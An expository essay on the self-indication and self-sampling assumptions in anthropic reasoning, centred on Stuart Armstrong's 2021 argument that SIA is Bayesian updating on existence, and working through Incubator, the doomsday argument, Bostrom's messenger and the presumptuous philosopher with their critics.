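# Is the self-indication assumption just Bayesian updating? Stuart Armstrong's argument and its critics

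## The two rules and what Armstrong's post claims

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a rule of anthropic reasoning, the field that asks what you may infer from your own existence and your place among observers. Under SIA, your existence is evidence for theories on which you were more likely to exist. Its main rival is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. The two rules can give very different answers about the size of the universe or the prospects of the human species, and philosophers and physicists have argued over them since the 1990s. Critics see SIA as an extra principle added to probability theory. Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, argued that SIA adds nothing to probability theory, at least as long as you have no exact duplicates.

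Bayesian updating starts with a prior for each theory, which is its probability before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the posteriors, the probabilities to hold after seeing the evidence. If there are two theories with equal priors, and the evidence is three times as probable under the first, the first has a posterior of 75%.

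### One coin toss, two answers

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named SIA, compares the rules in a thought experiment called Incubator. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (Bostrom 2002) describes an otherwise empty world in which a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one room with a black-bearded man inside. On heads it makes a second room as well, whose occupant has a white beard. The rooms are dark, so nobody can see his own beard, and everyone knows the set-up. You find yourself in one of the rooms. How confident should you be that the coin fell tails, first in the dark and then after the lights come on and you see that your beard is black?

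Bostrom points out that it is incoherent to answer one half both before and after you see your beard, even though the coin was fair. A white beard would have proved heads. If seeing one colour would raise your confidence in heads, seeing the other must lower it, so a black beard must make you at least somewhat more confident in tails.

SSA treats you as a random sample from a set of observers called the reference class, which here is everyone the machine created. In the dark you have learned nothing that bears on the coin, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. When the lights come on and you see your black beard, the probability of tails rises to 2/3, because everyone in the class has a black beard if the coin landed tails, but only half do if it landed heads.

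A follower of SIA already favors heads in the dark, because two observers who could be you exist on heads and only one on tails. Heads is therefore twice as probable as tails, which has probability 1/3. The black beard then favors tails by two to one, as before, making the two results equally probable.

| Rule | Tails, in the dark | Tails, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore everything but the coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
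| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Both rules come down to a weight for each possible world. Let n be the number of observers in that world who could be you, meaning that they fit everything you know about yourself, and let N be the size of the reference class there. Then:

- SIA weight = prior × n
- SSA weight = prior × n/N

Rescaling the weights to sum to one turns them into probabilities. In the lit room, n is 1 in both worlds, while N is 2 on heads and 1 on tails. The SIA weights are 1/2 for both heads and tails. The SSA weights are 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so tails has probability 2/3 after rescaling.

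The rules differ only in that SSA divides by N. When N is the same in every world, this division shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so the rules agree. For example, you are one of a hundred prisoners, each in a separate cell, and a coin toss decides whether ninety of the cells or only ten are blue on the outside. You learn that yours is blue. The SIA weights are 45 and 5, and the SSA weights are 0.45 and 0.05, so under either rule you should be 90% confident that most of the cells are blue.

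When theories differ about how many observers there are, a follower of SSA has to decide who belongs in the reference class. Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, the post just before the one at issue here, gives an example in which a coin toss puts one person in a tunnel on heads and 99 people on tails. You wake in the tunnel. If nobody else exists, the SSA probability of heads is 1/2. If 99 other people live outside the tunnel and count in the reference class, Armstrong's formula lowers the probability to 1/51, even though they give you no information about the coin. As the number of people outside grows, the probability approaches 1/100, which is the SIA answer however many people are outside.

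### The doomsday argument and the ad hoc charge

SIA has a bad reputation largely because it first appeared in discussions of the doomsday argument. That argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, takes your early place in the order of human births as evidence that fewer humans will ever live. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) puts the number of births so far at about 60 billion and considers two futures, one with 200 billion humans in total and one with 200 trillion. Under SSA, the chance of having exactly your birth rank is one in 200 billion in the first case and one in 200 trillion in the second. The first chance is a thousand times larger, so if you thought the two futures equally likely before considering your birth rank, you should now be about 99.9% sure of the one with fewer humans.

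Under SIA the effect disappears. Olum shows this in two steps. He first multiplies each prior by the number of people in that future, on the ground that you had more chances to exist in the larger one. This raises the odds of the long future a thousandfold. He then updates on your birth rank, which lowers them by the same factor. That leaves your priors, so the risk of extinction is whatever you estimated from asteroids, wars and the like. Exactly one person in each future has your birth rank, so n is 1 in both and the weights give the same result directly.

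The cancellation is exact, which looked suspiciously convenient. Dennis Dieks had raised the idea in 1992 as an objection to the doomsday argument, and others developed it for the same purpose. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001), Ćirković described the strategy as keeping SSA and adding a second assumption to compensate for it. He concluded that SIA was an "ad hoc hypothesis" with strange physical and epistemological consequences, and he found no compelling evidence for it apart from the cancellation.

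Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, also criticizes SIA. He allows that the cancellation may be the best point in SIA's favor, but says that using it against the doomsday argument begs the question. His more serious objection is that when you don't know your birth rank, nothing offsets the boost SIA gives to theories with many people, which leaves "a raw bias towards populous worlds that is very hard to justify". If heads in Incubator created a million people, a follower of SIA in the dark would be 99.9999% sure of heads. Even if the prior probability of heads were only one in a thousand, the figure would be about 99.9%. Bostrom finds this absurd, since nothing you can see in your dark room conflicts with your being the only person.

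These are separate charges. The one about motive seems to me weaker, or at least easier to answer, because a rule can be correct whatever first drew people to it, and Olum did offer other reasons.

One is about continuity. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates some smaller number that you know. Under SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly towards zero as that smaller number does. Under SSA, if nobody else exists, the probability stays at 1/2 as long as heads creates at least one person, then drops to zero when it creates none. The drop is less abrupt if the reference class also includes people who exist either way, so the point is far from decisive against SSA, but it is unrelated to doomsday.

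The stacked presentation also did SIA some harm, because dividing by N and then multiplying by N again looks like repairing a mistake. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, notes that what he calls SIA is what Bostrom called SIA and SSA combined. Stated as a single rule, prior × n, it has no division to undo and no reference class to choose.

### The post of June 2021

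Armstrong published his post on 4 June 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site, and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. He argues against the saying "SIA implies there are a lot of observers". He thinks it is popular because Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a woman who may wake once or twice and cannot tell the wakings apart, leads people to think that anthropic reasoning is all about duplicates. He never mentions the charge that SIA is ad hoc, but his argument is also a reply to it.

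The claim is that if your universe contains no exact duplicate of you, meaning no other observer whose experiences and memories are indistinguishable from yours, then SIA is the existence update. You multiply each theory's prior by the probability it gives to your existing, and rescale. (An outside observer who learned that you exist would, Armstrong adds, make the same update.) Write pᵢ for the prior of theory Tᵢ and qᵢ for the probability that you exist if Tᵢ is true. Then:

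P(Tᵢ | you exist) = pᵢqᵢ / (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

This formula is Bayes' theorem with "you exist" as the evidence. Armstrong derives it by noting that SIA gives the same answer for every reference class, so you can shrink the class until it contains only exact copies of you. If there is only one such copy, the formula follows.

Incubator shows why shrinking the reference class is harmless under SIA. With the lights on, you can start from both men and then update on the black beard, as above, or you can include only black-bearded men from the beginning. The second route gives n = 1 in both worlds, so the SIA probability of tails is 1/2, the same as by the first route. SSA gives tails a probability of 2/3 if the class contains both men, but 1/2 if it contains only black-bearded men, because n/N is then 1 in both worlds. Olum has a more pointed example, in which heads creates ten humans and tails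 creates the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. Under SSA, the probability of heads is 99% if chimpanzees belong in the reference class and 50% if they do not, so you have to judge the intellect of chimpanzees even though you know you are human. Under SIA, it is 50% either way.

A theory usually leaves open which of many possible worlds is the actual one, so its SIA weight is its prior, pᵢ, times the probability-weighted average of n over those worlds. If the class contains only exact copies of you, and there are no duplicates, n is 1 in the worlds where you exist and 0 in the others. The average of n is then qᵢ, the probability that you exist under the theory, so the weight is pᵢqᵢ.

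The last step fails when there are duplicates. If a theory makes it certain that two copies of you exist, its average n is 2, but the probability that you exist is 1. SIA therefore doubles the theory's weight, while updating on your existence doesn't change it. The men in the dark rooms may well be such a case, if nothing in their experience tells them apart. Armstrong deals with copies only in a footnote.

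For example, suppose two theories have equal priors, and you had a 2% chance of existing under the first and an 8% chance under the second. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance gives 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.05, gives the first theory a probability of 20% and the second 80%. A doctor would do the same calculation for a symptom that occurs in 2% of patients with one disease and 8% of patients with another, and nobody would consider it ad hoc. The total number of observers does not appear in the calculation and can affect the result only through its connection with your own chance of existing.

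Armstrong's account also explains the doomsday cancellation differently. You were born with your birth rank whether humanity ends soon or lasts for ages, so your existence has the same probability in both futures, and updating on it changes nothing. The account therefore involves no boost and no second shift that happens to cancel it. Ćirković complained that SIA had little to recommend it besides this result, but on Armstrong's account the result follows from Bayesian updating without any added assumption.

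A defender of SSA can accept all of this algebra and still reject the conclusion. The derivation starts from SIA and arrives at a Bayesian formula. It does not prove the main point in dispute, which is that you may treat your own existence like a symptom, as a fact that could have been otherwise and that you then learned.

### Armstrong's other positions

Armstrong had not always argued for SIA, and when he had, he had not always used this argument. In 2009 he posted a "proof" of SIA (the quotation marks are his) to LessWrong. He described a series of scenarios, each barely different from the last, and challenged sceptics to name the step at which their probabilities should change. One commenter accepted the series but doubted that it established SIA in general, since a coin with known chances differs from a theory about which you know nothing.

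By 2011, when he first set out his anthropic decision theory (revised in 2017), Armstrong had stepped back from the dispute. In that paper he advocates neither rule and argues that probability is the wrong tool for problems with identical copies, because the important question is which action to take. An agent's behaviour does not reveal which rule she follows, because someone who uses SSA and treats her copies' matching choices as part of her own decision will generally act like someone who uses SIA and does not.

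In the May 2021 post, Armstrong takes a similar view of probability itself. He holds that SIA and SSA answer different questions, each with a correct answer. SIA gives the proportion of all potential observers, pooled across the possible worlds, who have some feature, while SSA takes the proportion within each world and then averages over worlds. He illustrates the difference with a machine that creates 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, each with probability 1/4, in rooms numbered from 1. In every world that has people, 90% of them are among the last 90% created. But if you are in room 100, only the worlds of 100 and 1,000 people remain possible. They are equally likely, and you are among the last 90% only in the world of 100, so the proportion for people in your room is 50%. Armstrong thinks the doomsday argument switches from one question to the other.

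Four weeks later he called SIA "mostly just Bayesian updating". The two posts are compatible, since a question can be legitimate even if it isn't the one Bayes' theorem answers, but the June post is much more favorable to SIA.

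## Cases where you might not have existed: the poisoned cake and the messenger

An obvious weakness of the comparison with a symptom is that a doctor can find that a patient lacks the symptom, but nobody can find that they themselves don't exist. Armstrong's poisoned cake example tests whether this difference matters.

### The cake

Someone tosses a coin that may be fair, biased 3/4 towards heads or biased 3/4 towards tails. You consider the three equally likely. The coin stays covered while you eat a cake, then you uncover it and see tails. Tails had a probability of 1/4 with the heads-biased coin, 1/2 with the fair coin and 3/4 with the tails-biased coin, so the posteriors are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The probability that the next toss is also tails is the sum of each coin's chance of tails weighted by its posterior, which is 1/24 + 4/24 + 9/24, or 7/12.

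Now suppose you learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have been poisoned and you would have died before looking, so you could never have seen heads. Armstrong sees no reason for this to change any of the numbers, and he points out that one could in principle run the experiment and toss the survivors' coins again. Suppose 1,200 people take part, 400 with each of the three kinds of coin. About 100, 200 and 300 people from the three groups survive. Of these 600 survivors, about 25 + 100 + 225 = 350 get tails on the next toss, which is 7/12. A survivor who refused to update because she could not have seen heads would put the probability of tails at 1/2 and lose money betting at those odds.

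Armstrong then considers a case without the cake, in which a more powerful experimenter creates you if the coin lands tails and does nothing if it lands heads. If you are created, you can bet on the next toss, and Armstrong says the odds are the same as before.

This last version is the closest to SIA, but it does not distinguish SIA from SSA. Under either rule, the worlds where the coin landed heads are ruled out because you are not in them. The remaining worlds all have the same number of observers, so both rules give the same posteriors, again 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The example refutes only the view that existence can never be evidence.

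### Survival as evidence of safety

Armstrong thinks many people do reason this way about catastrophes that would kill everyone. They argue that if one had happened, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is no evidence about the risk. He parodies the argument with a lottery: if we had won, no losing version of us would exist to notice the loss, so our losing is no evidence about the odds of winning.

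He also has a proof. Suppose the world is either safe or dangerous, and that survival is no evidence either way, so that P(safe | survived) = P(safe). Then, by Bayes' theorem:

P(survived | safe) = P(safe | survived) × P(survived) / P(safe) = P(survived)

The same steps show that P(survived | dangerous) also equals P(survived). Survival is then equally probable in both worlds, which contradicts the set-up's assumption that the dangerous world is riskier.

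Saying that survival is only weak evidence has a similar problem. For example, suppose humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the last century in the safe world and a 30% chance in the dangerous one. If you began with even odds, you should now be 75% confident that the world is safe. Someone who moves only to 60% treats survival as one and a half times as likely in the safe world, when we assumed it was three times as likely. We may still have been lucky, as Armstrong says, but survival is some evidence that we were not.

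Someone who takes her survival for granted can avoid the proof's conclusion. You give a probability of 1 to any fact you already know, so she can give her survival a probability of 1 in both worlds. She can do this without believing that the two were equally risky, because her probabilities describe her opinions, not the risk in each world.

But then her prior for the safe world must already reflect the fact that she survived. Two commenters on the June 2021 post argued over whether it would. One said you can know a fact without having taken it into account when you chose your priors. The other could not see how you could leave out your own existence, since anyone would reject a theory on which they could not exist. That reasoning rules out theories that gave you no chance of existing, but it doesn't help you choose between a theory that gave you a 2% chance and one that gave you 8%. If you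 got your prior from engineers' reports on how often missiles misfire, for example, it does not yet take your survival into account.

### From killing people to never creating them

Someone can accept that survival is evidence but deny that being created is. In 2009, Armstrong tried to rule out this position with a series of scenarios. The first has a hundred people in a hundred rooms, one with a red door on the outside and 99 with blue doors. You wake in one of the rooms and should be 99% confident that your door is blue.

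In the next scenario, someone tosses a coin an hour after you wake and kills the person behind the red door on heads, or everyone behind a blue door on tails. If you survive, the probability that you are behind a blue door stays at 99%, because you had an even chance of surviving behind either color. One commenter thought it should fall to 50%, because the coin decided which color was left.

Armstrong then changes the story in small steps. First, the coin toss comes before anyone exists. Then the survivors hear the rules only after the killing. Next, the victims die before they wake. Finally, the victims never exist, so heads produces 99 people behind blue doors and tails produces one person behind a red door. If you still say 99%, you have given the SIA answer. SSA gives 50% if nobody else exists.

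For a follower of SSA, the answer changes at the step where the victims no longer wake before they die. If they wake, they belong in the reference class, which has a hundred members however the coin lands, and the answer is 99%. If they never wake, they never become observers, so the class has 99 members or one, and the answer is 50%. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists*, a LessWrong post from 2023, argues that avoiding SIA's results requires "a puzzling epistemic asymmetry between failing to create and creation", and SSA's different treatment of victims who woke and victims who never did looks like an instance.

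A defender of SSA can answer that it matters whether you had an earlier opinion to update. If everyone wakes first, you did, because you thought your door was 99% likely to be blue. If the victims never wake, there was no earlier time when you and they were all wondering about your doors. The cake differs from being created in the same way. Before eating it, you could have planned how to update if you survived, but nobody can plan how to update on being created.

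### Bostrom's messenger

Bostrom's objection is about how you learn that you exist. In his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, he asks you to imagine that you are an angel who thinks God is equally likely to create one universe or many. A messenger tells you that a particular universe, α, exists. If he went to look at any universe and happened to see α, you have learned nothing about how many there are, because he would have reported some universe in any case. If he set out to discover whether α exists, his report is evidence for many universes, because α was more likely to exist if God made many.

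What you should conclude from a fact depends on the selection procedure, meaning the process by which you learned it, including what else you could have learned. Bradley (2012), in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, illustrates this with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Suppose every fish in your net is longer than six inches. If the holes in the net are six inches wide, this doesn't suggest that the lake has no small fish, because the net couldn't have caught them.

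In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a later chapter of the book, Bostrom describes a messenger for whom SIA would be right. The messenger picks an observer at random from all possible observers, checks whether that observer exists, and reports that it does. Bostrom says your own case is different because the messenger could have found that the observer didn't exist, but "you could not have learnt that you didn't exist". He thinks you should treat yourself as a sample from actual observers only, because only actual observers treat themselves as samples.

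Your existence could be evidence even though you could never have learned that you did not exist. You could not have learned that the cake had killed you either, and your survival was still evidence. Bostrom grants that your existence counts against theories on which there were unlikely to be any observers in your reference class, "but that's as far as it goes".

Suppose each universe has a 10% chance of containing observers, and all inhabited universes have the same population. There is 1 universe under the first theory, 20 under the second and 200 under the third.

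| Universes | Chance that at least one is inhabited | Expected number inhabited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 88% | 2 |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 20 |

If you know only that you exist, Bostrom would multiply your priors by the chances in the middle column. Your existence then strongly favors 20 universes over one, but hardly favors 200 over 20. Under SIA you multiply by the expected numbers, so 200 universes gain ten times as much as 20. Bostrom's update levels off because, he argues, two effects balance. With more inhabited universes, any particular one is more likely to exist, but you are less likely to be observing that one rather than another.

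Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, asks whether the existence of life is evidence or something to take for granted. Baxter argues that if life is extremely rare among possible histories, its existence favors theories on which many histories are real, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The standard objection is that nobody could observe a lifeless world. Baxter replies that this explains why we don't observe one, but not why there is life. Baxter assumes without proof that life's existence is evidence, but this assumption is weaker than SIA. The evidence is that some history contains life, whoever lives in it, and Bostrom already allows that kind of evidence.

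A parallel dispute concerns the fine-tuning argument, which infers a designer or many universes from the fact that the constants of physics are suitable for life. Critics object that nobody could have observed unsuitable constants. Kotzen, in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, agrees that you have to take account of how you got your evidence but argues that this objection fails.

### Does Ann exist?

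The remaining disagreement is about theories that all make it likely that someone exists but differ in how many people there are. Suppose there are ten possible people, one of whom is Ann. A machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one of the ten at random, and on tails it creates nine of them at random.

An outsider who knows the set-up asks whether Ann exists and hears that she does. The probability of that answer was 1/10 on heads and 9/10 on tails, so the outsider should now be 90% confident of tails.

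Another outsider picks someone at random from the people who exist, and the person picked is Ann. On heads, the probability of this was 1/10. On tails, Ann had a 9/10 chance of existing and then a 1/9 chance of being picked, which also comes to 1/10. This outsider should stay at 50%, even though both outsiders know that Ann exists. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives a general rule with the same two factors: the probability that a person exists and the probability that she is selected.

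Ann herself should be 90% confident of tails under SIA and 50% under SSA, if everyone the machine created is in the reference class.

This example makes Bostrom's remark precise. The outsider who asks about Ann is equally likely to hear yes or no. A yes raises the probability of tails to 90% and a no lowers it to 10%, so on average it stays at 50%, as it should. Ann can only hear yes. If she follows SIA, she becomes more confident of tails in every world where she is around to update, which looks like a rigged test. A critic commenting on the 2023 post raised a related worry, that updating on your existence can violate the rule that you should not expect evidence to move you in a known direction.

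But the people who ate the cake were in the same position, and they were right to update. If the machine runs 200 times, Ann will exist in about 10 of the 100 runs with heads and 90 of the 100 with tails. If she bets on tails whenever she exists, she wins 90% of her bets. The SSA figure of 50% is right for a person picked at random from the inhabitants of each run, and the dispute is over whether Ann should think of herself as picked that way.

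Bradley, who rejects SIA and defends the doomsday argument, has a similar example. If a fair coin lands heads, an urn contains one ball, equally likely to be large or small. If it lands tails, the urn contains one large ball and one small ball. You shake a ball out through a hole in the urn, and it is small. If the hole was wide enough for either size, the probability of getting a small ball was 1/2 on both heads and tails, so you have learned nothing about the coin. If only small balls fit through the hole, the probability was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so the probability of tails rises to 2/3.

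When nobody literally selects anything, Bradley treats talk of selection as a metaphor. To choose the right model, he asks whether you were certain to learn the fact if it was true. From Ann's point of view, if she exists, she is obviously certain to learn that Ann exists. This matches the case of the small hole and gives 90%. But she might also reason that, for all she knew beforehand, she could have been Bob, and would then have learned that Bob exists. This matches the case of the wide hole and gives 50%.

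Bradley reasons in the second way about a miniature doomsday argument. There may be one person or two, and you learn that you are person 1, who exists either way. Bradley says this discovery favors there being only one person, because you might have turned out to be person 2, in the sense that you did not know which person you were. Bostrom likewise denies that SSA implies you could have been a sixteenth-century human, because it only fixes certain conditional probabilities.

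This makes the second line of reasoning less strange metaphysically, but Ann may never have been unsure who she was. SIA has a similar problem, because she was never unsure whether she existed. Both rules require her to reason from a state of ignorance she was never in, and the dispute is over which state to imagine.

### The exchange under Armstrong's post

In the comments on the June 2021 post, the LessWrong user dadadarren objected that whether an outside observer would agree with SIA depends on how the outsider learned of your existence. In dadadarren's view, an outsider who samples possible observers and finds you should agree with SIA, but one who samples actual observers should agree with SSA. The outsider could define the class of observers so narrowly that only you fit it, but dadadarren doubted that the outsider would have any reason to single out your characteristics.

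Armstrong replied that he meant an outsider who was always going to ask whether dadadarren existed and get a yes or a no. How people learned a fact, and what else they could have learned, often changes what they should conclude, but he said this was not a specifically anthropic problem.

He is right about that, but the same reply also supports SSA. The outsider who picked a person at random and stayed at 50% was also doing ordinary Bayesian updating, but on a different fact. So even if SIA is Bayesian, that doesn't settle which fact Ann has learned.

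dadadarren accepted the clarification and restated the dispute as whether you should agree with the outsider who asked about you by name. Followers of SIA say yes. Halfers, who answer one half in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, generally say no. dadadarren granted that SIA has an advantage here. Ann and the outsider can meet and tell each other everything they know. If she follows SIA, they both say 90%. If she is a halfer who says 50%, she must explain what she knows that she cannot communicate.

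One candidate is the meaning of "I". *Sleeping Beauty Problem, Anthropic Principle and Perspective Reasoning*, another LessWrong post, argues that you understand "I", "here" and "now" directly, while anyone else has to pick you out by your features, and that switching between the two perspectives produces paradoxes. The outsider asked about a person with a certain name, whereas Ann is thinking about herself. Perhaps she can't pass that thought on. But it is hard to see why that should lower her confidence in tails from 90% to 50%, when she and the outsider agree about the machine, the coin and everyone's chance of existing.

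### The process that created you

The 2023 post defends SIA in much the same way as Armstrong, with an example that works like Incubator. Both theories include ten people in red shirts, one theory adds a hundred people in blue shirts, and your shirt is red. Under SSA, your red shirt favors the smaller population by eleven to one. The post counters that you were less likely to exist if the smaller population is the real one, "so the probabilities wash out". It also questions reasoning as if someone had drawn you from a reference class, when nobody did.

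A commenter raised the same question about SIA, since nobody drew you from a pool of possible people either. The commenter advised investigating the causal process that created you and reasoning accordingly, instead of assuming that either rule always applies. Another objection in the comments was that SIA treats humanity as a random sample from a finite set of immaterial souls.

Joe Carlsmith prefers SIA, but he is uneasy about this picture too. In *Learning from the fact that you exist*, he imagines God pulling possible people out of a hat. The more people God pulls out, the better your chance of being among them. Carlsmith finds the story behind SSA stranger, because in it God seems determined to create you however the coin lands. He expects a defender of SSA to reply that, since you do exist, you must exist in whichever of the remaining worlds is actual. That is true, but it does not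 follow that you were equally likely to exist in all of them. Similarly, humanity has survived whether the actual world is safe or dangerous, but it was more likely to survive in a safe one.

When the process is known, using Armstrong's formula already amounts to following the commenter's advice. Suppose the machine always creates Ann and adds eight others on tails. She was certain to exist either way, so her existence is no evidence about the coin, and she should stay at 50%. If the machine draws names at random, as before, she should move to 90%. SSA gives a worse answer in the first case. It implies that Ann should be 90% confident of heads, because she is the whole reference class on heads and only a ninth of it on tails. This is the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, and nothing about how the machine created her supports it.

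The advice is harder to follow outside thought experiments. The machine's design sets Ann's chance of existing, but nobody has a list of the people the universe might have contained. To apply the formula to cosmology, you have to judge how much a larger population would have raised your chance of being in it.

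## The Presumptuous Philosopher: does existence favour a crowded universe?

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story about cosmology, told in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two. The universe is finite under both, but it contains a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴) under one and a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) under the other. Theoretical considerations favor neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely.

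The philosopher is simply applying SIA. With equal priors, the weights are 0.5 × 10²⁴ and 0.5 × 10³⁶, so the odds are a trillion to one in favour of the more crowded universe. Bostrom doubts that this argument would impress the Nobel committee, and he can't see a relevant difference between this case and the dark rooms of Incubator.

The doomsday argument, which SIA cancels when you know your birth rank, does not offset the factor of a trillion here, because for that you would need to know your position among all the observers in the cosmos. Your position among humans is at most evidence about what fraction of species die out early, not about how many species there are.

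### Armstrong's three theories of life

Armstrong would say that the philosopher misdescribes SIA. On Armstrong's account, SIA favors theories that made your own existence likely. It makes the existence of other observers more probable only if their existence is connected with yours, and the weaker the connection, the smaller the increase.

One of his examples has three theories of life. On the first, every planet has a 25% chance of life. On the second, Earth-like planets have a 50% chance and all others have none. On the third, life is certain on Earth and impossible anywhere else. Our existence favors these theories in the ratio 1:2:4. If they had equal priors, the Earth-only theory, which predicts the least life, now has a probability of 57%, and the theory with life all over the universe has 14%.

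This shows that SIA doesn't automatically favour crowded universes, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's objection. The Earth-only theory does well because it specifies that Earth is the planet with life. Suppose instead that exactly one of a million planets has life, and each is equally likely to be the one. Earth's chance of life is then one in a million. In the crowded universe, every planet has a 25% chance, so our existence favours that universe by 250,000 to one. Bostrom's two theories are like this pair, since neither refers specifically to Earth or to you.

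To apply the existence update to them, you need your chance of existing under each. Suppose every observer has the same tiny chance ε, independently of the rest, of being you, in the sense of having exactly your genes, memories and so on. The chance that none of N observers is you is (1 − ε)ᴺ, so your chance of existing is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ Nε, as long as Nε is much smaller than 1.

If ε is 10⁻⁵⁰, your chance of existing was about 10⁻²⁶ in the smaller universe and about 10⁻¹⁴, a trillion times higher, in the larger one. Updating on your existence therefore gives the philosopher's answer without any rule about counting observers.

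The weak point is the assumption that more observers meant more chances for you to exist. This is fairly natural if "you exist" means that someone with exactly your qualities exists, because the random processes that could produce such a person run a trillion times more often in the larger universe. It is less natural if "you" means a particular individual who could only have come from your parents, on this planet. Suppose the larger universe is the smaller one with more galaxies added, and you know that Earth is in the part they share. You were then equally likely to exist in either universe, so your existence is no evidence for the extra galaxies.

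But nobody knows that about Earth. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein (2024) discusses a similar worry, that you could not have been born at any other time. If a poker player who thinks everything happens by necessity gets ten royal flushes in a row, you should still suspect cheating. Even if the flushes were necessary, it was improbable beforehand that they would turn out to be. Similarly, even if your origins are essential to you, you can still ask how likely a theory made it that a planet with those origins would exist. This makes it reasonable to link N to your chance of existing, but it doesn't prove the link, and Bayes' theorem cannot supply it.

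### How much larger a population?

In July 2021, Armstrong worked out how much SIA changes the number of civilizations you should expect. Let ρ be the probability that advanced life arises on a given planet. You are unsure of ρ, and your prior for it has mean μ and variance σ². Life on this planet has probability ρ, so updating on it multiplies the prior at each value of ρ by that value. The new mean is the old average of ρ² divided by the old average of ρ:

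μ′ = (μ² + σ²)/μ = μ(1 + σ²/μ²)

If your prior is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Finding that Mars is dead brings the mean back to 1/2. Armstrong also tried published estimates for the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of stars and the fraction of planets with life to estimate how many civilizations we could detect. The expected number of civilizations rose about sevenfold per planet and 32-fold per galaxy. When he also assumed fewer than one civilization per galaxy, because we see none, the increase was about 21-fold, from 0.027 to 0.56.

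Armstrong points out that the factor of seven can't be compared directly with the factor of a trillion, because they measure different things. He adapts Bostrom's story so that ρ is one in a trillion on one theory and 1 on the other, with equal priors. SIA still makes the crowded theory a trillion times more probable than its rival, but the expected density of life only doubles, from about 1/2 to about 1, because you already gave a probability of one half to a universe in which every planet is inhabited. If your prior odds were a trillion to one against the crowded theory, the update would make the two theories equally probable and raise the expected density from about two in a trillion to one half.

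So Armstrong accepts the philosopher's arithmetic but rejects the idea that SIA always has such dramatic results. His short beginner's guide includes the rule that anthropic reasoning doesn't favor either of two theories with the same population. For example, Earth might have the only life within reach because the right conditions are rare or because some disaster regularly destroys them. Our existence doesn't favor either explanation. He warns that the rule is oversimplified. A theory that puts the only life on Mars has just as small a population as his Earth-only theory, but it gives you no chance of existing.

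The July calculation doesn't fully cover Bostrom's original story, because it assumes that this planet exists and updates on whether it has life. If two universes differ only in size, ρ is the same in both, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the larger one. When a commenter raised the difference between density and total numbers, Armstrong replied that the argument works for totals too. It does, but only if you stop assuming that the planet exists and treat a larger universe as having had more chances to produce you.

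### Lower priors for large universes

Olum also thinks the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally likely before anyone counted observers. He compares the case with a single accepted theory on which many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others. On that theory, you would be right to think you almost certainly live in one of the large ones.

But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior because the universe it describes is so large. A crank might claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". Every reputable scientist rejects this, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in 10^(10^100), so SIA would make the crank's theory almost certain unless its prior were extremely small. Olum finds the same problem outside anthropics. If a stranger asked you for a dollar and promised to return ten tomorrow, you would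 refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised ten million. If you are maximizing your expected money, your confidence in him must fall at least as fast as his promises grow. If priors for universes fall in proportion to size, the larger universe in Bostrom's story starts out a trillion times less likely, and SIA only restores even odds.

Bostrom and Ćirković reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that scientists who value simplicity want theories with few independent assumptions, not universes with little matter. Cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in an enormous universe, and many think it is infinite. The thought experiment also stipulates that the two theories are equally plausible once the physicists have weighed such considerations.

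They then change the story so that Olum's prior can't help. In 2200, there are two new theories that agree about the size of the universe, but on one of them observers are a trillion times more densely spread. Nobody can check this directly, because civilizations are so rare on either theory that we shouldn't expect another within our horizon. The philosopher again favors the crowded theory by a trillion to one. The physicists offer him a bet on their experiment: he will pay them ten thousand dollars if it favors the sparse theory, and they will pay him one thousand if it favors the crowded one. He accepts and loses. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so he still favors the crowded theory by a million to one, and he takes the same bet again.

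The philosopher looks foolish because Bostrom and Ćirković chose an experimental result that contradicts him. Yet anyone with justified odds of a trillion to one in favor of something should remain confident after one contrary result from a test that errs once in a million times. The open question is whether the philosopher's odds were justified.

The philosopher may have a better case here than in the original story. If the density differs because life is more likely to arise on each planet, he can take Earth's existence as given and point out that the crowded theory made life here a trillion times more likely. That is ordinary evidence of the kind Armstrong describes, and it doesn't assume that extra galaxies give you extra chances. Bostrom would answer that nobody finds themselves on a lifeless planet, but nobody who ate the poisoned cake could have seen heads either. The philosopher can't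 use this defence if the crowded theory just has more planets that can support life.

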